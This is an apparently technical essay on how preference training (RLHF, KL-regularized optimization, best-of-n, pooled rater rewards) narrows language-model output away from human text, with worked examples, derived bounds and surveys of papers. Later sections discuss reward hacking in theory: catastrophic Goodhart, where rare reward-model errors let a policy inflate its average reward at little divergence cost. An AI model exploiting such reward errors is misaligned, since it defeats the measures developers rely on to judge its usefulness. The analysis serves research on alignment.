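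Repetitive output can also come from the examples that a model learns to imitate. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites typicality bias as one reason models reuse names such as Elara and Elias. But it also describes an investigation that traced a recurring story pattern, about a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, which would still be there if the raters changed.

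### Sharpening and shifting

If the reference model matches the human distribution, typicality bias sharpens that distribution. The most common human reply remains the most common, but the model gives it more often than people do. A taste for a polished assistant style instead shifts the distribution, so that a kind of reply people rarely give becomes common.

Suppose that one person in a thousand answers the rainy-Sunday question with a neatly formatted list of options. If a judge scores the list one point above every other reply and has no other preference, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the list 96% of the time. A reader who sees one reply, equally likely to be from a person or the model, can then tell which one wrote it about 98% of the time. With the sharpened distribution in the last row of the table, the reader would be right only 73% of the time, because the model usually suggests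 a film, as many people do.

An evaluation of whether single responses look human will therefore detect a shift more easily than sharpening. The 93.3% result in *Too Good to Be Real?* is evidence of a shift in style, while typicality bias could explain why a model keeps telling the same joke.

The two tastes can also conflict. A rater might like both familiar wording and a list format that is rare in human replies. Whether the combined reward favors the list depends on how strong each taste is, so a trained model's style can't be predicted from typicality bias alone.

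### What happens when raters disagree

The discussion so far has assumed a judge with a single set of tastes, but developers usually collect comparisons from many people and fit one reward to all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what that reward represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

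They prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives, with raters pooled together. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

A pooled reward can be highest for a reply that most raters don't consider the best. Suppose that, without the oven, 60% of raters rank the film first, bread second and bed third, while the other 40% rank bread first, bed second and the film third. Each rater always chooses the reply they rank higher.

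| Reply | Wins against film | Wins against bread | Wins against bed | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Bread | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Bed | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The film beats each alternative in a direct comparison, but bread gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to staying in bed. If the reference model copies people, who suggest the film twice as often as bread, then bread makes up 91% of suggestions at the optimum for β = 0.1. This result differs from both what most people write and what most raters like best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

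The winner also depends on which responses the raters see. If no model had suggested staying in bed, the film would have beaten bread 60–40 and received the higher reward. Since the responses usually come from language models, the pooled reward partly reflects what those models produced.

Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented figures, that including information about the grant makes a reply one unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. Including it raises average usefulness by 3.2 units, but users prefer the reply without it in 80% of comparisons. If the reference model includes it in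 half of its replies, the optimum at β = 0.1 includes it in about one in a million.

The pooled reward ranks responses by average usefulness in some cases, such as when disagreement is the same kind of random error for every response. But the researchers prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, because a small inconvenience and a large benefit can produce identical records of who preferred what.

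They also tested pooling on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for a model trained on both. The model trained on both had therefore learned a compromise that neither group of raters had been asked to apply.

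*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes such a reward as the utility of a "mythical user". The paper compares the best average utility a model could give users with the average it actually gives them. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and b measures how reliably each user chooses the more useful response. If each user supplies only one comparison, every training method has a worst case in which the best possible average is at least about b/2 times the actual one. With b = 5, users could end up with about 40% of the utility they might have had. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about b if the model can move any distance from the reference model, and it can grow exponentially with b if that distance is limited.

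An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower figure of about b/2. It finds a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. In the example with three replies and no limit on distance, it would always suggest the film, which corrects the choice of winner but still gives everyone the same answer.

### Would a perfect judge remove the problem?

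If biased or badly pooled judgments cause the departure from human text, collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not remove it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the effects of typicality bias and pooling persist as preference data grows. More data gives a more accurate estimate of the raters' choices, including their biases.

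Suppose a judge has no bias toward familiar text or an assistant style and knows exactly how useful each reply is. This judge would not reward text merely for looking polished, so a model might produce fewer replies that people would never write. But people's replies to the same question are rarely all equally useful. If bread is the best suggestion for a rainy Sunday, the optimal model at β = 0.1 still suggests bread more than 99.9% of the time, even though the judge's scores are correct.

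The problem also arises without the KL-regularized objective. With the original scores, the win rate against a randomly chosen human reply is 75% for bread, 56% for the film, 35% for bed and 19% for the oven. Weighted by how often people give each reply, these rates average 50%, as they must under any judge. So unless every reply wins exactly half the time, at least one wins more than half, and a model can beat people by giving that reply more often than they do. Copying people is the best way to win only if the judge, on average, favors none of their replies.

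A more reliable judge can make the output narrower. If raters make so many mistakes that they choose the better of two equally common replies only 60% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 still produces the worse one about 2% of the time. If more careful raters choose the better reply 90% of the time, the worse one appears only about once in 3.5 billion replies.

A different judge could still keep a model close to human text if it scored people's replies almost equally. At β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.01 between two replies changes their relative odds by only about 10%. A judge could also compare a set of the model's replies with a set of human ones and penalize repetition. The value of suggesting bread would then depend on how often the model had already suggested it, which is impossible when each reply has a fixed score.

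## The case that leaving the human distribution is intended, and the replies

Preference training moves a model away from the mix of replies that people write, even if the judge scores every reply correctly. Many researchers don't regard that as a failure, because people consult an assistant to get a good answer, and a randomly chosen person's answer is often poor. These researchers consider human text excellent training material, but they don't think a model should aim to match it.

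Much of the argument began with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), a November 2022 post by a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its assistant model text-davinci-002 and found that the assistant's replies to one prompt were often nearly identical. Some readers responded that this was largely what OpenAI wanted.

### One good answer instead of a random one

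Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the claim is 80% likely given what the model has learned. A model that treats the question as text to continue might say yes 80% of the time and no 20%. The readers replied that a good assistant should say "probably" every time.

A small calculation supports them. Suppose users who hear "yes" or "no" become certain, and users who hear "probably" believe the claim with 80% confidence. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0, their error is the squared difference between that value and their confidence.

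| Model's answer | Chance that two users hear different answers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes 80% of the time, no 20% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Always yes | 0% | 0.20 |
| Always "probably" | 0% | 0.16 |

The random answers keep the most entropy but leave users with the worst beliefs. Always saying "probably" has zero entropy and is also far from human text if few people would answer that way. Users of base models seem to want something similar, since they often lower the temperature to get more reasonable answers.

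The reply's supporters acknowledged that a model may not be good enough to say "probably" at the right times, and may say yes every time instead. A researcher can recover the 80% from a base model by reading the probability it assigns to "yes". But if training has pushed that probability to nearly 100%, the 80% can't be recovered from either the answer or the probabilities.

### Matching text can require falsehoods

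Factual errors are another reason to leave the human distribution. Kalai and Vempala proved that a language model must sometimes state falsehoods if it is calibrated to its training text, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The reason is easiest to see with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday the corpus mentions only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of items seen once to estimate how often the next item will be new, so about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text from the same source should be new. A model that matches the source must also produce new birthday statements about 20% of the time. But it has no information about which dates are right, so roughly 364 in 365 of its new statements will be false.

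The model could avoid these errors by repeating only birthdays it has seen, or by writing "I don't know when she was born". Either choice would make its text less like the source and more useful to a reader. The people who wrote the corpus didn't need to do either, because they knew the birthdays. The model produces falsehoods because it reproduces the form of their statements without having the facts.

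This is a good argument against pure imitation, but a weaker one for preference training as developers practice it, because leaving the human distribution helps only if the judge rewards the right departures. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. A judge who can't check a birthday may also prefer a confident date to an admission that the model doesn't know.

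### Acting requires a predictable future

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that the conflict has a deeper cause than the choice of judge. They distinguish a world model, which predicts what text will come next in any document, from an agent model, which produces text to achieve a goal. An agent that begins a long answer with "There are three reasons" must be able to rely on its later output containing three. A predictor that reads those words in a stranger's document should remain uncertain, because the stranger may give only two. Li and colleagues propose that agent modeling requires low uncertainty about the distant future, while world modeling requires uncertainty that matches how unpredictable the text actually is.

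They first tested whether preference-trained models predict text less well. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for Llama 2 and OLMo base models and for RLHF models built from them. The RLHF models were consistently worse across nine collections of text, including web pages and scientific papers, where the result isn't surprising, but also assistant conversations much like those used in post-training. The RLHF models still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection, so the lost ability was not easy to recover, although more training might have recovered it.

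The RLHF models were much better than the base models at predicting their own output, giving the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human-written text, the RLHF models were slightly more uncertain than the base models, so the loss of entropy was largely confined to the RLHF models' own output.

Li and colleagues then used nucleus sampling to generate 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. This method draws each token only from the most probable ones that together reach a chosen share of the probability. They set that share at 90% for the RLHF model and 70% for the base model, which gave the two sets of responses similar diversity in short word sequences. The RLHF responses still had much more in common. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of them, and about a quarter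 shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. Asked to compare Python and JavaScript, the RLHF model wrote the same long passages in the same order in nearly every response, with varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they work like an outline for the answer.

They also trained a linear classifier to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activations. It was more accurate at predicting the RLHF model's own text one to three tokens beyond the next one than at predicting the base model's. That is consistent with planning, but it would also happen if the RLHF model just wrote more predictable text.

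The experiments establish that these models had narrow, self-predictable output. They don't establish that agents need it. Predictability matters to an agent once it has a plan, and nothing requires every response to follow the same plan. The entropy of a response can be split accordingly:

H(response) = H(plan) + H(response | plan)

This holds if the response reveals the plan. An agent needs the second term to be small, but it could choose its plan at random and keep the first term large. A thousand essayists each know roughly where their essays are going, and the essays still differ. A perfect copy of human writers would have both their coherence and their variety, so the tradeoff can't hold for every possible model. It may well hold for models with limited ability, which could complete a few familiar outlines more easily than many unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest combining an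 agent model with a separate world model, so that one system can do both jobs.

### More meaning from less entropy

A fall in entropy is also less serious than it sounds if most of the lost variety was in wording, such as the choice between "watch a film" and "see a movie".

In *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) object that earlier studies of diversity ignored response length. They measure the total entropy of everything a model might write in reply to a prompt, including the uncertainty about when it will stop. They also measure how the entropy per token, called the entropy rate, correlates with length. A positive correlation means that longer responses carry more uncertainty per token instead of being padded with predictable words. Preference-trained models had a stronger positive correlation across tasks and model families,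 even when their total entropy was lower.

After controlling for model family, task, prompt and length, the researchers also found that alignment nearly tripled the strength of the relationship between entropy rate and semantic diversity. Extra uncertainty was much more likely to produce responses that differed in meaning in aligned models than in unaligned ones.

That result doesn't imply that aligned models have more semantic diversity overall. If diversity were proportional to the entropy rate, and alignment tripled the ratio but cut the entropy rate to a quarter, diversity would still fall by 25%. The variation could also be meaningful without resembling the variation among people. Still, the result weakens any argument that treats entropy itself as worth preserving. Li and colleagues' anchor spans are evidence on the other side, since responses that share whole sentences offer less choice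 than their short-sequence diversity suggests.

### Narrow output that nobody asked for

The defense of "probably" covers questions that have a best answer, but Janus's most persuasive examples are questions without one. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily toward 97. Across differently worded prompts, text-davinci-002's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

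People are bad at choosing random numbers, so a biased answer might have been a faithful imitation. Janus therefore tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still favored some numbers over others. Its answers were spread fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session, but much less evenly when the same code appeared inside a chat. The model could evidently produce something close to random numbers, and the conversational format suppressed this ability.

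Other examples involved whole passages. Janus had the model continue a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, written in the clipped style of an internet forum, and the narrator repeatedly left just as the story got going. When Janus edited the middle of a reply about whether bugs are real, the model usually adapted to the edit for a sentence or so and then returned to almost the same ending, which Janus calls an attractor.

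Raising the temperature didn't restore variety. At 1.4 it made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before the model stopped giving its most common answer. Janus concludes that the training changed more than the overall sharpness of the distribution, since undoing the change would require knowing which alternatives were sensible.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. When readers asked text-davinci-002 only "Are bugs real?", it began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There" 36% of the time. The answers beginning with "There" usually claimed that there was no simple answer. When asked to answer clearly and concisely, the model gave a straightforward answer more than 95% of the time.

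Janus originally blamed RLHF, then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used it to train text-davinci-002, and added a prominent correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model didn't collapse to 97 on Janus's first prompt, and the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher across four prompts. The older base model davinci also reproduced the abandoned story, with the narrator leaving in six of ten continuations at a low temperature. The post notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 found poorer calibration after RLHF, so it doesn't clear RLHF entirely.

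A critic answered in the comments that entropy per token was the wrong thing to measure. Text-davinci-003 wrote cheerful rhyming verse almost regardless of what the critic requested, and a model can vary its wording a lot while still producing the same kind of text. Janus's post includes an extreme case that Paul Christiano recounted from his time at OpenAI. Researchers there accidentally trained a model too hard for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended up at wedding parties. The stories might still have differed enough before the wedding to give normal entropy at every token.

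Defenders of preference training largely accept the random-number example as a fault. They attribute it to scoring each reply separately, which gives a judge who sees a single 97 no reason to mark it down. Equal rewards for every integer would preserve the reference model's even spread. But if noise in the ratings raised 97's score just 0.1 above that of the other hundred integers, the KL-regularized optimal policy at β = 0.01 would output it 99.5% of the time.

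### Does web text deserve special status?

If a narrow range of replies can be a mistake in some cases and an improvement in others, developers could try to design a reward that distinguishes the two. Someone who wants ten different story ideas could reward the model for varied sets of ten. Critics of matching human text prefer this approach and see closeness to web text as a temporary substitute for specifying what one wants. They value the KL penalty mainly for practical reasons. It keeps the model trying different replies during training and stops it from moving to strange text faster than the reward model can learn to judge it.

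Korbak and colleagues, who interpret KL-regularized training as Bayesian inference, hold that even a reward that perfectly captured human preferences wouldn't justify a model that produced only the top-scoring text. Some readers disagreed, arguing that a person who wants the shortest route through a maze gains nothing from a spread of slightly longer ones. The better argument for the Bayesian view is that nobody has a perfect reward, so training shouldn't discard the prior, which is the pretrained model. Web text contains much human knowledge and many human values, and judging only text that resembles it is easier for a reward model than judging every possible string.

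This disagreement partly reflects differences in what people want language models to do. If a model is meant to make decisions, closeness to human text matters only if it improves those decisions. But people who consult a model about what the world contains also need its probabilities to be accurate.

Some safety researchers go further and would rather condition a predictive model than train it for reward. Conditioning means selecting the part of the model's distribution that fits a description. For example, developers can label training texts by rating, train the model to predict them with their labels, and then ask for a text that follows the label "good". By Bayes' rule,

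P(y | good) = P(y) P(good | y) / P(good)

Supporters argue that a model trained to predict text is easier to trust because its training penalizes any departure from accurate prediction. A hidden tendency to steer text toward some goal would therefore raise its loss, whereas training for reward has no such check. *Taking LLMs seriously as language models* (2026) similarly argues that base models lack only the "handles" that would make their knowledge easy to use, and that developers can add these without sacrificing the models' "statistical integrity".

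Skeptics point out that people wrote the web in pursuit of their own goals, so a model conditioned to do something useful will imitate goal-directed writers too. Some conditions are stranger than any reward, such as a request for a text by a future superhuman AI. No person has ever written such a text, and the prediction could be dangerous because it is accurate. Skeptics also see no clear reason why predicting web pages should be safer than predicting careful demonstrations written in a laboratory.

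The two methods are mathematically closer than this dispute suggests, because the KL-regularized optimum can be read as a Bayesian posterior, which is a form of conditioning. They differ in how rare the selected replies can be.

### How selection multiplies harm

Quantilizers, proposed by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, put an exact limit on that rarity. A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs of a trusted distribution by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative proportions. Since it divides the original probabilities by q and drops the rest, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(y) is the harm an output causes, and is never negative, then

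E_quantilizer[h(y)] ≤ (1/q) E_trusted[h(y)]

With q = 0.5 in the rainy-Sunday example, the model suggests the film 60% of the time and bread 40%. Its average score rises from 0.7 to 1.4, and expected harm at most doubles. The same limit applies to conditioning on a label, with P(good) in place of q.

The guarantee matters most when the judge makes a rare but serious mistake. Suppose one reply in a million is harmful, and the judge gives all the other replies the same score but wrongly scores the harmful one two points higher.

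| Method | Chance of the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| Copying the trusted distribution | 0.0001% |
| Quantilizer with q = 1% | 0.01% |
| KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1 | 99.8% |
| Maximizing the score | 100% |

A KL penalty limits only an average, so a high enough score can outweigh it no matter how rare the reply was. The quantilizer's limit instead applies to each reply separately.

But the limit restricts good replies as strictly as bad ones. If one person in a million could solve a hard mathematics problem, a quantilizer with q = 1% would produce that solution at most once in 10,000 attempts. Lowering q to one in a million would allow it every time, but would also permit a millionfold increase in harm. The guarantee also depends on the starting distribution. If human text already causes some harm on average, a large multiple of that harm may be unacceptable. For tasks where almost everyone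 would fail, there is little reason to stay close to what people write.

### One reply or many

On more ordinary requests, the answer depends heavily on how many replies one counts. Suppose each of the four groups in the rainy-Sunday example wants the suggestion its members would have given. The table shows how many users see the suggestion they want.

| Replies each user sees | Always the film | Independent draws from the human distribution | A different reply each time, most common first |
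|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 40% | 73% | 100% |

Copying the distribution of human answers does worse than repeating the most common answer when each user gets one reply, but does better when each gets two. The average also doesn't show which users benefit. The one person in ten who wants to clean the oven never gets that suggestion from the model that always suggests a film, but has a 34% chance of getting it in four replies sampled from the human distribution.

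*Generative AI mode collapse* offers a similar explanation of why the problem persists. Preference training often makes the default answer much better, which users notice at once, while the loss of diversity shows only across a large collection of outputs. That loss harms particular uses. Writers keep getting the same style and rhymes. People who sample many times to find a correct answer gain little, because the extra samples resemble the first. Social scientists who use a model to stand in for a population get one kind of respondent.

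For the first two groups, the last column of the table supports the critics of the human target. A system that deliberately offers different replies serves users better than random draws from the human distribution, and a reward for variety could train it to do so. Social scientists, however, need a model that matches human frequencies. If 30% of people would stay in bed on a rainy Sunday, the model should give that reply 30% of the time, and one that offers each of the four replies equally often gets the number wrong.

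## What can be proved when the score is a judge's preference

Whether a model has to depart from the distribution of human text is a separate question from whether it should. The theorems about images and translation don't settle the first question, because a judge of chat replies has no original to compare them with. Part of the theory still holds without an original, and a simpler argument replaces some of the part that doesn't.

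### No hidden original

A judge's score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the reply y. The reply the judge likes best scores highest, even if no person would write it.

Blau and Michaeli's result that perfect realism at most doubles the lowest error is specific to squared error, so it doesn't apply to preference scores. Ratios of Bradley–Terry scores are meaningless because adding a constant to every score leaves all preferences unchanged. On the rainy-Sunday question, people average 0.7 and the best model 2.0, but scores of 10.7 and 12.0 would describe the same judge.

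Because win rates have a fixed scale, a perfect copy of people is trivially within a factor of two of the best possible win rate. It wins half its comparisons with people, and no model can win more than all of them. The same bound doesn't hold for losses, because the copy loses half the time and a better model might almost never lose.

Giving the model more information doesn't remove the conflict either. In compression, the tradeoff disappears once the receiver has enough bits to recover the original exactly. A chat model already receives the whole prompt, but people's replies to that prompt still differ in how much the judge likes them.

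The tradeoff curve keeps its general shape when the score is a judge's preference. Let S(P) be the highest average score of any model whose pooled replies are within divergence P of human text. S(P) never falls as P rises, and it is concave if the divergence is convex, by the same reasoning as for images. Flamich and colleagues' theory of translation already allows for scores that, like a judge's, depend only on the input and the output. But the curve's shape alone doesn't prove that matching human text conflicts with maximizing the score.

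A judge's score can't replace the divergence in these theorems. Human text has the lowest possible divergence from itself, but the model that always suggests bread wins 75% of its comparisons with people. A win rate of 50% doesn't show that a model matches people either. A model that suggests bread 55% of the time and cleaning the oven 45% of the time wins half its comparisons, although its total variation distance from people is 0.70.

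### The least distance that a win rate requires

The following bound is an original derivation, not a published theorem, but it needs only the definitions. Let h(y|x) be the distribution of people's replies to prompt x, and π(y|x) the model's. Let g(x, y) be the chance that reply y beats a random human reply to x. The judge may be inconsistent or have circular preferences. The bound requires only that, for any two replies y and z, the chance of y beating z and the chance of z beating y add up to one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. Evaluators can ensure this by showing the two replies in random order.

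As in the rainy-Sunday example, a model that copies people on every prompt wins exactly half its comparisons with them. For any other model with win rate w,

w − 1/2 = E_x[Σ_y (π(y|x) − h(y|x)) g(x, y)] ≤ E_x[TV(π(·|x), h(·|x))]

TV is total variation distance, the most that the average of a function with values between 0 and 1 can differ between two distributions. The inequality holds because g is such a function. A win rate of w therefore requires an average total variation of at least w − 1/2.

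Pinsker's inequality states that KL divergence, in either direction, is at least twice the square of total variation. Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average, the average KL divergence is at least 2(w − 1/2)².

A more careful calculation gives a stronger bound on total variation. If the distance on a prompt is t, the model's and people's reply distributions overlap by 1 − t. Both replies come from this overlap with probability (1 − t)², and the model then wins half the time. Even if it wins every other comparison, its win rate w is at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2. Solving for t gives t ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − w)), which also holds when t and w are averaged over prompts.

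| Win rate against people | Total variation, simple bound | Total variation, stronger bound | KL divergence, from the simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

So no model can match people on every prompt and also beat them more than half the time, whoever the judge is. The tradeoff can be very small, since a win rate of 51% requires a distance of only 0.01. The bound gives only the minimum distance. The model that leaned toward bread won 62% of its comparisons, which requires a distance of at least 0.13, and its actual distance was 0.4.

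The bound also doesn't imply that the output becomes narrower. A model could replace people's worst replies with thousands of different better ones, which would raise both its win rate and its variety.

This applies only when the model's text is compared with text written by people. A model that matched human text perfectly could win 90% of its comparisons with a poor model, so a high win rate against an older model is not evidence that the newer one departs from human text.

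The bound applies to any question with two options, including which of two texts looks more human. In the experiment with 134 answers to questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, annotators preferred the models' direct answers in 60.4% of pairs but found them more human in only 6.7%. If we ignore sampling error, the first figure implies a distance of at least 0.11 from the human answers in the test, and the second implies at least 0.63. Asking annotators which text they prefer can therefore reveal far less of the distance than asking them who wrote it.

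### The price of beating the starting model

Developers usually measure a trained model's win rate against the model they started from. The smallest KL divergence from the starting model needed to reach a given win rate can then be calculated exactly if the judge ranks all replies without ties or mistakes and no single reply is common. Each reply can be represented by a number u, the share of the starting model's replies that it beats. For replies from the starting model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

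In best-of-n selection, adding the opponent's reply to the n draws makes n + 1 draws from one distribution, each equally likely to be the best, so

win rate = n/(n + 1)

The best of n replies has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

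Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared this with the cheapest possible policy, meaning the one with the lowest KL divergence for its win rate. They proved that the cheapest policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(cu), where a larger c gives a higher win rate. It is the KL-regularized optimum with a reply's rank in place of its reward. Its win rate and divergence are

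w = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c

KL = c w − log [(e^c − 1)/c]

| Draws | Win rate | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Lowest possible KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 1.833 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.615 | 3.615 |

Best-of-n therefore achieves its win rate with almost the smallest divergence possible. At high win rates, the divergence is close to log [1/(1 − w)] − 1, so each halving of the share of losses adds about 0.69 nats.

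Another original derivation shows that no judge allows a lower KL at a given win rate than a strict judge does. In any group of starting replies with total probability a, the replies win half the time on average against each other and at most every time against the rest, so their average win rate is at most 1 − a/2. With a strict judge, the top-ranked replies reach this limit for every a, so no other judge lets a model gain more by moving the same probability. Formally, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives KL(π‖h) ≥ c w − log E_h[e^(cg)] for every c, and E_h[e^(cg)] is largest under a strict ranking.

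This strengthens the earlier bound for one direction of the divergence. If a model beats people 80% of the time, the KL divergence from the model to people must be at least 0.62 nats, whereas Pinsker's inequality gave a minimum of only 0.18.

### Common replies and real judges

Language models have a finite number of possible replies, and some are common. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formulas for win rate and KL divergence are upper bounds in this case. With two equally likely replies, the win rate can't exceed 75%, because the better reply ties with itself half the time and a tie counts as half a win. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while its formula keeps growing with n.

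If no reply has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ and the win-rate formula by at most (n − 1)δ/2. With four draws and no reply more likely than one in a million, these errors are negligible. But Beirami and colleagues found that the KL formula was already far off at about 20 draws for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where one answer dominates.

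The rainy-Sunday question has only four replies, so the formulas overstate both the win rate and the KL divergence. If the starting model copies people and the judge always picks the higher-scoring reply, best-of-4 wins 77% of comparisons, with a divergence of 0.56 nats from the starting model. If the judge instead chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the same outputs win only 67%.

Developers can also fine-tune a model to imitate winning replies. Zhang and Ranganath consider the case in which both candidates come from the starting model and training succeeds perfectly. On each prompt, the new model's win rate against the old one is

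w = 1/2 + 2 Var(g)

where g is again each reply's chance of beating a random reply from the starting model. If the judge likes all the replies equally, g doesn't vary and nothing improves. A strict judge gives a variance of 1/12 and a win rate of two-thirds, the same as best-of-2. With the rainy-Sunday scores, the figure is only 56%.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of replies, while the KL-regularized optimum also depends on how far apart their rewards are. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that, for single outputs with continuous rewards, the two policies coincide only when the rewards have a particular exponential distribution. In the notation above, the reward must equal a constant plus β(n − 1) log u.

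The difference can still be small. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that the KL divergence between the two policies was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000 in random examples with more than 1,000 possible outputs. It also proved that the two policies become equivalent for long outputs under strong assumptions about how a model generates text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this result from independent tokens to tokens that depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, if the total reward is a sum of local rewards.

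The long-output result concerns the divergence per token, so the total gap may still grow. It also requires an enormous number of draws unless the model stays very close to its starting point. For a 500-token reply, a divergence limit of 0.01 nats per token corresponds to about 150 draws, and 0.1 nats per token to about 5 × 10²¹.

### When average reward costs almost nothing

A higher average reward doesn't always require a larger KL divergence, because a few replies with enormous rewards can raise the average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, whose chance of exceeding a threshold t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For any such reward with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily small.

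The proof works by raising the chance of a reward above t from p to c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, since each of these rewards is larger than t. The divergence is roughly (c/t) log (1/p). For a heavy-tailed reward, log (1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the starting model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, which makes its average reward 1.5. The chance of a reward above one million is then one in 10¹⁸. A policy that produces such rewards once in a thousand replies has an average reward of about 1,500, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.034 nats.

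The other 999 of every 1,000 replies are as varied as before. If the huge rewards come from errors in the reward model, the replies may be no more useful on average than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

This exception doesn't apply to win rates. The total variation distance in the example is about 0.001, so the policy can win at most 50.1% of its comparisons with the starting model. Even a reply with a reward of a billion counts as only one win in a comparison. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards rule out the problem for the same reason.

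Raising the average reward also requires a minimum KL divergence when rewards are light-tailed. If rewards follow a bell curve, raising the average by m standard deviations requires at least m²/2 nats, so the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier experiments found this square-root pattern for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and that later theory showed it is an upper limit.

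Existing reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model, and the scores were close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out rare extreme rewards.

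Li, Qian and Mou (*What should post-training optimize?*, 2026) assume that the upper tail of the reward distribution follows a bell curve, and they cite earlier evidence for this across several pairs of language models and reward models. But a reward with light tails can be inaccurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that real usefulness can still grow if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of that usefulness, but they think real errors probably aren't independent.

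### Matching people overall but not on each prompt

The win-rate bound concerns conditional match. A marginal match of the pooled replies can survive even the highest possible win rate.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and people answer each with A half the time and B half the time. The judge prefers A for the first prompt and B for the second. The best policy always answers A to the first and B to the second. Its win rate against people is 75%, counting a tie as half a win, because it beats the half who gave the other answer and ties with the rest. Its pooled replies are half A and half B, exactly like people's, even though it has lost all variety on each prompt. It is therefore impossible to prove that every judge creates a tradeoff between preference and marginal match.

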